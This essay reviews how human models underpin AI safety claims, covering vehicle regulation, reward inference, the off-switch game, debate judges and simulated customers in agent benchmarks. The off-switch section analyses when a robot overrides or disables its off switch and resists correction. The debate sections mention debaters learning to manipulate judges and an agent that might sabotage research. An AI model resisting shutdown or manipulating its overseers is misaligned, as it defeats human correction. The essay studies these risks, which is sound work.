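In June 2026, the UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, countries have six months to object to draft Regulation 185, the version of the rules that provides for vehicle approval. It will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

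Automated cars must still perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). But GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that the rules rely less on fixed pass-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case, and monitoring of the cars in use. A proposed explanation of the standard, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose how to define a competent and careful driver, as long as they explain their choice. They could use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach, or both, and no approach would be preferred in advance.

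This flexibility lets manufacturers adopt better models without waiting for an amendment, but it could also make errors harder to find. Olleja and colleagues could test the models in Regulation 157 because the models' rules are public and open-source versions exist. A model that appears only in a manufacturer's safety case may not be tested by outsiders, much as Boeing's assumptions about pilots stayed in its internal documents. Monitoring can partly make up for this, but only once the cars are in traffic.

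The European Union's separate rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This standard compares the automated vehicle with actual traffic, including careless drivers, so applying it doesn't require deciding what a careful driver would do. However, it is hard to check before a car goes on sale, because doing so would take billions of kilometres of driving.

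The EU has limited these vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* set out requirements for lifting the limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars must avoid every collision with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path. Regulators can require this without a model of a human driver, partly because the cars may not exceed 30 km/h.

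## Proofs that rely on people to reveal goals or judge answers

Researchers could test the driver models against recordings because a recording shows when a driver braked. But recordings don't show what the driver wanted. Some proposals for safe AI rely on machines to infer people's goals from their behavior, or on people to judge which of two AI systems is right. The proofs behind these proposals include a human model that links a person's choices to their goals or to the correct answer. Errors in such a model can be harder to find than a wrong reaction time because there is often no independent evidence of the goals or the correct answer to check it against.

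### Inferring goals from choices

Reward inference usually relies on the Boltzmann model, in which the probability that a person chooses option i rises exponentially with its value to them, vᵢ:

P(i) = exp(b × vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(b × vⱼ)

The number b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At b = 0 they choose at random, and as b grows they almost always choose the best. For two options, the formula becomes

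ln(P(1) / P(2)) = b × (v₁ − v₂)

so a program that assumes a value for b can convert the frequency of each choice into a difference in value.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper choosing between an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull-looking pack that contains more peanuts. Suppose that the cheap pack is worth 1 more to the shopper and that their true b is 1, so they buy it on 73% of visits. A robot that assumes b = 5 will calculate a difference in value of ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 5, or about 0.2. It ranks the packs correctly but underestimates the strength of the shopper's preference by a factor of five.

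This error is harmless if the robot compares only values that it inferred from the same shopper, because it shrinks them all by the same factor. It matters when the robot compares those values with one it learned another way. For example, if the shopper has said that a trip to another shop costs them 0.5, the robot won't make the trip to get the cheap pack, although it should.

A systematic bias does more damage. Suppose the shopper still prefers the cheap pack but often fails to notice it, and so buys the flashy one on 70% of visits. The robot now assumes the correct b of 1 and considers two possibilities, that the cheap pack is worth 1 more or that the flashy one is. Each flashy purchase multiplies the odds in favour of the flashy pack by e (about 2.7), and each cheap purchase divides them by e. After ten visits, seven of them ending in a flashy purchase, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to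 1, in favour of the wrong answer. After 100 visits they are e⁴⁰, or more than a hundred million billion, to 1. The robot would also have little reason to suspect its model, which predicts flashy purchases on 73% of visits, close to the actual 70%.

Freedman and colleagues call this a misspecified choice set, because the robot has the wrong list of options the person was choosing from. They simulated people who showed a robot routes across small grids containing lava, and compared the robot with one that had the correct list. The median loss was zero, so the error often made no difference. The results were worst when the best route was unavailable to the person and the robot's list also left out some routes that were available. The average loss was 2.06 in that case, compared with 0.23 when the robot's only mistake was to include extra routes, among them the best one. In the extreme case,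 a person picks the least bad of several poor routes, but that route is the worst on the robot's list, so the robot infers that the person prefers long routes through lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options, which makes this worst case less likely. That would not help in the peanut example, where the robot wrongly includes an option that the shopper never saw.

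### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly how far a person can depart from each of three standard models of behavior before the inferred goals become unreliable. They assumed unlimited data, so sampling error plays no part. Here, a plan is a rule for what to do in every situation, and a reward is a numerical score for each step.

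| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the best plan correct | Errors that leave the ranking of all plans correct |
|---|---|---|
| The person always takes a best action | None | None, and even a correct model does not reveal the full ranking |
| Boltzmann | Any error, if the best action is still the most likely one in every situation | Only a wrong b |
| Maximal causal entropy, in which the person values reward plus some randomness in their own actions | A wrong weight on randomness, and other errors with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

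The peanut examples fit the Boltzmann row. A wrong b preserved the ranking, while the overlooked pack reversed it because the better option was no longer the more likely choice. The condition for keeping the best plan has to hold in every situation, which is demanding because people have many habits they would rather not have.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong assumption about how steeply the person discounts future rewards. This follows from the fact that many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the program assumes a discount of γ, which means that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Give every situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and add

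γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a sequence of steps these additions cancel, except for a starting term that no action can change. A person with discount γ would therefore behave in exactly the same way, and the program cannot tell the two rewards apart.

If the person's real discount is δ, the additions no longer cancel, and each step keeps an extra (γ − δ)Φ(s′). With γ = 0.95, δ = 0.94 and Φ = 1,000 in one situation, the program may infer a reward of 10 for entering that situation when the person doesn't care about it at all. This false reward has no upper limit because Φ can be arbitrarily large.

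In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how far apart the true and inferred rewards can be. Their scale runs from 0, where the two rewards rank all plans in the same order, to 1, where the order is reversed. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which the two rewards are largely unrelated.

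They also proved that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a good estimate of the reward if the person's behaviour departs even slightly from the model. With b = 1, a shopper who values the cheap pack only 0.01 more than the alternative buys it 50.25% of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.75%, the robot infers the opposite preference.

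These are worst cases, and some of them would do little harm. The shopper with the slight bias loses only 0.01 when the robot buys the wrong pack, but this registers on the scale as a complete reversal because the scale ignores the strength of preferences. However, the same data could come from a shopper who cares a great deal and chooses very erratically. In the discount case, a program that favours small or simple rewards would probably not choose one that contains a Φ of 1,000. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward remains a candidate.

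### Conditions that keep the error small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also prove a negative theorem, but the proof depends on a contrived person who behaves like the model except at the exact actions in the data set. When actions are continuous, as steering angles are, each exact action has almost no probability, so this person hardly differs from the model overall, even though the data set contains only the actions where they do differ.

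Their positive theorem concerns the average over data sets that the person might produce. Let θ be the numbers that describe the true reward and θ̂ the program's estimate. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities p and the modelled ones q, which is Σ p ln(p/q), averaged over the situations the person gets into. Then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

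The left side is a squared distance, so making D a hundred times smaller makes the guaranteed distance ten times smaller.

The theorem requires that a single reward fits the data best and that both the real person and the model are strongly log-concave in the reward, with constant c. Log-concavity means, roughly, that if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more likely. The constant c reflects how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. If people act nearly the same way whatever they want, c is close to zero and the bound permits almost any error. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy log-concavity, but they give a simple navigation task that violates it.

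For short-sighted people, they proved that D grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. The results differ because the proof requires that only one reward fits best. This excludes the family of rewards that Φ generates, which makes a small error in the discount so dangerous. Skalse and Abate object that the requirement fails in most real problems.

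The bound can also be too loose to help. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.95 and 0.94, it allows D to be as high as 33. A model could satisfy that bound while giving a probability of about 1 in 200 trillion to an action that a person always takes.

In experiments, small errors in the human model did much less damage than this. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the program had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The experiment started with a model of a near-perfect player and gradually mixed in the real players' behaviour. As the model improved, so did the estimate of the pad's position, and no small error in the model led to a large error in the estimate.

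This evidence is encouraging but limited. The unknown reward was a single number, which allows little of the ambiguity that worries Skalse and Abate. The researchers also represented the ten players with one program trained to imitate them all, so the test did not cover differences between people.

### Learning more from a biased person

A bias is harmful when the program doesn't account for it, but when the program does, the bias can make a person's behaviour more informative. If a perfectly consistent shopper always buys the cheap pack, the program can infer only that the cheap pack is better, whereas if an inconsistent shopper buys it 73% of the time, the program can use b to infer how much better it is.

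Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that in some cases perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann behaviour reveals everything. They also simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible rewards that weighted speed and other goals differently. Drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, but short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front.

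| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability the program gives to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The percentages are geometric means calculated from the reported log losses. With four possible rewards, 25% is no better than guessing.

In all these cases the program had the correct model of the driver. When Chan and colleagues had the program treat biased people as Boltzmann choosers, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, such as short-sightedness, even if it got the degree wrong.

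The remaining problem is finding out which biases a real person has. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because nobody can look up a real person's true reward to check the answer. In general, a program can't learn the biases from the same behaviour it uses to learn the reward. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both from one data set. For example, someone who keeps buying the flashy pack may be overlooking the other one or may like the packaging, and a program needs other evidence to tell which.

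### The off-switch game

The same kind of human model can determine whether a machine lets people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot designed to do what is best for a person without knowing for certain what that is. The robot can carry out a proposed action before the person can intervene, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and let them decide.

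Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who judges perfectly would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Deferring to that person is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so the robot does better by 1 on average if it doesn't disable its off switch.

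Now let the person make the wrong decision with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.1 × q × 10 = 9 − 10q

| Person's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 8 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 8 |
| 10% | 8 | 8 |
| 20% | 7 | 8 |

The robot is indifferent when the person's error rate is 10% and overrides the person above that. This threshold equals the probability that the action is bad, and the same rule holds more generally. The action is worth +V with probability 1 − p and −V with probability p, where p is less than a half, and the person errs with probability q. Acting is then worth V(1 − 2p) and deferring is worth V(1 − p − q). Deferring is better exactly when q < p, meaning the person makes mistakes less often than the robot would by going ahead.

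A robot that is 99% sure of its plan will therefore defer only to someone who is right more than 99% of the time. This threshold changes when the stakes are unequal. If a bad action loses 50 instead of 10, the robot in the example should defer as long as the person errs less than about 36% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain what the person wants will defer only if the person is perfectly rational. For example, they say an automated car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

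The robot has to estimate both p and q, and either estimate can be wrong. Suppose it puts the chance of a bad action at 5% when the true figure is 40%, and the person errs 10% of the time. It will override the person and average 2, when deferring would have averaged 5. The off switch exists for robots that are wrong in this way, but by their own estimates they have the least reason to keep it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar result by Carey, in which a machine with a wrong initial belief about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even in the framework designed to prevent this.

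An error in the other direction is less dangerous. If the robot assumes a perfect judge and the person errs 20% of the time, the robot achieves 7 instead of a possible 8, but the off switch still works. Designers might therefore prefer a model that overestimates the person's judgment, at least when the person isn't a toddler. They could also make the robot less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many possible actions.

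For imperfect people, they used the Boltzmann model again. With b set so that the person errs 10% of the time when 10 is at stake, the error rate is about 45% when 1 is at stake and only 1% when 20 is at stake. Under this model, people judge best when the most is at stake. Londner and Moss's radar data on pilots suggested the opposite. People who supervise AI systems may not resemble pilots, but a robot that uses this formula would overestimate the judgment of a supervisor who does badly in emergencies.

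In the game, the person is also the robot's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about the goal from that source, and only then decide whether to act.

### What debate requires of its judge

In the off-switch game, the person knows whether the action is good for them, but people may not be able to tell whether an AI system's answer to a hard research question is correct. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the systems for winning, in the hope that the best way to win is to be honest.

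A weak judge can in principle settle a hard question without checking the whole argument. One debater divides a claim into smaller claims, the opponent challenges one of these, and they continue until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge. If each of 30 steps has two branches, the full argument has more than a billion endpoints, but the judge examines only one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cites the main theoretical result, which is that a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can decide any question in NEXP if the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and cross-examination is allowed. NEXP includes problems whose solutions can be too long for the judge to read.

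This result assumes that the judge makes no mistakes at the endpoints. If a human judge is wrong about one endpoint in 1,000, the wrong debater could win far more than 0.1% of debates, because a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weaknesses can build an argument whose crucial step is one the judge gets wrong.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) states the assumption formally. Irving models the person as a function H that takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness. M is an imaginary procedure that examines the whole argument and consults H as needed. The assumption is that M(H), the procedure with this person as its judge, is safe. Debate is only a faster way to approximate M. Irving points out in an online comment that if people are systematically biased, the assumption can fail whether or not the debate training worked.

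Random mistakes are much less of a problem, because M can ask H the same question many times and take the majority answer. If each answer is independently right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers the 60% to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Asking more often then makes the wrong conclusion look more certain, as more data did in the peanut example.

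### Two premises in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer trains the agent through debate and has to argue that its wrong answers are too rare to cause serious harm.

A simulated judge decides the debates in this plan, since training needs far more verdicts than people could give. The argument therefore has to assume that people's systematic errors are limited, and that the simulated judge's systematic departures from people's judgements are limited too. These errors can add up, so if people are wrong in 3% of cases and the simulation departs from them in 2%, the simulated judge may be wrong in up to 5%.

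Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people in trial debates on subjects where the answers are known, such as mathematics, but note that the results may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers. They worry that a simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. They expect getting good human input to be "one of the most challenging parts" of the case and conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

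Nobody has settled how much systematic error would be acceptable. Buhl and colleagues list this as an open problem, and Wei Dai raised a similar question in a comment on Irving's post. Buhl and colleagues hope that people are less biased about AI research than about moral or emotional questions. That may be true, but Irving points out in a comment that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which is a bias within AI research itself.

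Earlier successes with human judges may also have been partly misleading. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, January 2026) reanalysed work that seemed to show that simple methods help people supervise AI. It found that the human judges had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve, so those results are weak evidence about supervising models that know more than their judges.

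### People and language models as judges

Most debate experiments need a cheaper judge than a person, so researchers often use a language model weaker than the debaters. The gap in ability is meant to resemble the one between people and a more capable AI. Researchers sometimes widen the gap by letting only the debaters see a text that contains the answer. Debate has helped judges in that setting, but the results are mixed when the judge can see everything the debaters can.

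Some evidence suggests that model judges resemble human ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses weaker models as judges, cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time. But Zheng and colleagues also found that model judges favour answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers they wrote themselves. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agreed with human ratings of debate speeches as well as the human raters agreed with one another, yet strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. A model judge can therefore agree with people on average and still differ from them systematically, which is enough for a debater to exploit.

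Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared the two kinds of judge directly. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short turns. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The study collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. These are the results for people and for two models that received no instructions about what to believe beforehand:

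| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% fewer |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 37% fewer |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 43% more |

Researchers who had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 might have concluded that debate misleads judges, although its drop in accuracy narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Testing GPT-5.2 instead would have correctly shown that debate improves judges' accuracy, but how closely its improvement matched people's depends on the measure. Its accuracy rose by a third as many percentage points as theirs did, though debate removed a larger share of its errors.

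The comparison is not quite fair, because the models already knew most of the answers and so had less to gain and more to lose. Carro and colleagues also tried to give models false beliefs like those of some human judges, but in most settings debate still did not help the models as much as it helped people. People's accuracy after the debate was well below what either model achieved before it, and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put the 95% confidence interval for people's accuracy after the debate at about 47% to 68%.

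Debate worked better with people than consultancy did. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and people's accuracy did not change significantly (from 51.25% to 48.75%).

If developers train debaters with a model as the judge, the debaters may learn to exploit its errors, much as agents can learn to please simulated users. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of debate training. In the first, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker model as judge made answers to mathematical questions more accurate, but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge. In the second, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training led to less exploitation of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback, so debate may reduce the problem without removing it.

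Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury of diverse judges might prevent this because its members would not all share the same errors. When Carro and colleagues tested the idea by combining people's verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When the judges were models, no way of combining the verdicts significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. In panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority corrected theirs, while the reverse was true in diverse panels.

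## Language models playing the customer in agent benchmarks

Language models stand in for people who use AI systems as well as for people who evaluate them, as the model judges in debate experiments do. Developers need hundreds of conversations to measure how reliably an AI agent (a language model that can take actions through software tools) handles customers' requests, so they usually have a second language model play the customer. In 2026, two research teams tested this kind of simulated user by having people play the customer instead.

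### How τ-bench works

Both teams used a benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in *τ-bench* (2024). It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task runs as follows:

1. The simulated customer receives a hidden instruction that describes who they are, what they want and which compromises they would accept.
2. The agent receives a policy document, such as the rules for refunds, and tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders.
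3. The two exchange messages. The agent cannot see the customer's instruction, so it has to ask for what it needs. The customer cannot see how the agent uses its tools.
4. The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal.
5. A program compares the final database with the single correct outcome. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. The agent succeeds only if it passes both checks.

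In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent should process the return, leave the other items alone, and state both savings, 54.04 and 41.64.

The final check is quick and needs no human judgement, but it relies on the simulated customer playing the part correctly. If this customer chose the exchange instead, the database would end up wrong and the agent would be marked as having failed. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed shop conversations and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. In another conversation, the simulated customer approved the lamp the agent recommended without checking its features. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers also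 vary in skill and that a good agent should cope with this.

### The customer as part of the measuring instrument

A τ-bench score describes an agent paired with a particular simulated customer. In the first of the two human studies, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) began by changing only the customer. The agent was always GPT-4o, and the tasks were always τ-bench's 115 retail tasks.

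| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by almost 9 percentage points. In the original tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o scored only 3.5 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo on the same tasks, so changing the model that plays the customer can affect the score more than changing the agent. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had been trained on the tasks.

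The simulated customer also affects the benchmark's measure of reliability, which is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts was below 25%. Yao and colleagues had set the randomness of the agent's replies to zero and left the customer's high, so most of the variation between attempts probably started with the customer. An agent that does well on this measure can handle eight versions of a customer played by one model, but eight real customers may differ from one another much more.

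### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customer in all 165 tasks. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through a crowd-work site, gave them the customers' instructions, and had them chat with an agent built on GPT-5.2. Three people did each task. The researchers then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulated customers.

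The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the people and with up to 77.8% of the simulated customers. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people but as low as 22.2% with simulated customers, so a developer who tested with the most favourable simulator would have to expect 64% more failures in service than in the test. The 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, so the typical gap is smaller, but the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

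Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", and their counts of what customers wrote suggest how it arises:

| Behaviour | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
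| Messages that express certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o), 16.5% (CoSER-8B) |

Researchers trained two small models, UserLM-8B and CoSER-8B, to imitate users or fictional characters. Simulators used less accusatory language than people did.

One human participant played a customer returning an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and an order number, but the participant typed only a name and a postcode. After an identification error, the participant tried a username, and later could not say which order it was. The conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three messages, so the agent had fewer chances to go wrong.

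Simulated users can also rate the agent afterwards, but their ratings were too generous. GPT-5.1's ratings exceeded the participants' by 55% of the scale's length for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance.

### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into a User-Sim Index that runs from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover behaviour: style, the way customers give information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each one averages several measures like those in the table. If M is the simulator's value on a measure and H is the human value, the score is

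100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

which is 100 if the two are equal. GPT-4o gets 48 for politeness (49.0% against 15.3%) and 7 for short messages (1.0% against 29.0%).

Another score reflects how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The last one depends on the calibration error, which is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and with real users, taken over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Grouping the tasks keeps errors on easy and hard ones from cancelling out. Suppose the agent succeeds with simulated customers on 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and with people on 65% and 55%. Both average 60% if the groups are equally large, but the calibration error is 0.15. The index is

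(style + information + clarification + reaction + ratings + 100 × (1 − calibration error)) / 6

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while comparing different groups of human participants with one another gave a score of 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 74.7.

For a safety claim, the calibration error matters more than the other five scores, because the claim is about how often the system fails. But adding 0.10 to the calibration error lowers the index by only 1.7 points. GPT-5.1 had an index of 73.5 and a calibration error of 0.172, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had an index of 61.9 and a calibration error of 0.086, almost as low as the 0.081 between groups of people. A developer who chose between them by index would pick GPT-5.1 and get success rates twice as far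 off as with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### An attempt to fix the gap by prompting

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated customers less polite and less forthcoming by giving GPT-5-mini a new prompt on 50 of the tasks. They told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
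|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt made the simulated customer less polite and less forthcoming, as intended, but it also made the customer express uncertainty twice as often as people do. Signs of emotion became rarer, although the prompt asked for frustration. The test covered only one prompt on one model, and the calibration error is noisy with so few tasks, since the same model with the standard prompt had an error of only 0.10 on all 165 tasks. A better prompt might still work, but a developer would have to check it against people, because a change that makes the conversations look more natural can make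 the success rates less accurate.

### Errors that depend on the task and the speaker

Seshadri and colleagues looked more closely at the tasks and people for which the simulation is inaccurate. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and had each person complete four shop tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

The tasks came from a set of 18, with three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the number of times the agent succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design.

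The agent's success rate with American participants was 45.2%, close to its rate with simulated customers, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points (0.151 on the scale used above). The simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of people.

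The errors were larger for some groups than for others:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The average success rate for speakers of Standard American English was almost exactly what the simulation predicted. Speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, succeeded much less often. The gap was largest among people over 55, with success rates of 33.4% for AAVE speakers and 52.1% for Standard American English speakers. Only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE, but the overall difference between dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education,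 experience with AI and task difficulty. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

A simulation can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues compared 45 failed conversations with simulated customers to 45 with people, matched by difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the failures with people, where the customer was usually at fault. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and learn less about how it handles a customer who misreads the task or leaves something out.

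Changing the simulated customer's prompt had mixed results. Telling the customer to use polite expressions sparingly reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of the standard dialect. Giving the customer an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

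### Why the studies can disagree about the direction

Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators make an agent look too good. Seshadri and colleagues' simulation also did so on average, predicting a 50% success rate when American participants produced 45.2%, but they found errors in both directions. The two studies disagree about hard tasks, probably in part because of how Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty.

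They sorted the tasks by success rate in the same simulated runs that they later compared with runs involving people. At the hardest level, the simulated success rate was 0% by definition, so any error there had to be an underestimate. Some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked, because an agent that succeeds with simulated customers 20% of the time on a task has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of failing all five runs. More simulated runs would probably have produced some successes on those tasks. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by defining difficulty as the average success rate across all their simulators. Chance explains the overestimate at the 60% level less well, although that result rests on only three tasks.

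A simulated customer who volunteers every detail makes the agent's job easier, but one who loses track of a complicated instruction can make the task impossible. In Zhou and colleagues' study, agents succeeded less often with each of the four models specially trained to imitate people than with human customers. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions rather than to greater realism. General-purpose models may have similar trouble playing customers with complicated requests. In one of the shop tasks, for example, a customer whose card won't cover the order has four options to try in turn.

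The studies also used different agents and tasks, and Seshadri and colleagues compared people with only one simulator. The direction of the error can therefore change with the simulator and the task, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated score.

### What can be said for simulated customers

Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. Simulating the customer in a shop task cost Yao and colleagues about 23 cents, while Seshadri and colleagues' human participants needed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. A simulator that raises every agent's score equally would still rank the agents correctly.

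Neither human study tested whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each paired people with only one agent. Suppose agent A succeeds with 80% of customers who volunteer every detail and 55% of those who don't. Agent B asks more questions and succeeds with 75% and 70%. A simulation in which every customer volunteers everything would favor A by 5 points, but if only half of real customers do, B is better, at 72.5% to 67.5%. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents first, then having people do a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking. Researchers can also use a small human sample to correct the simulated results statistically.

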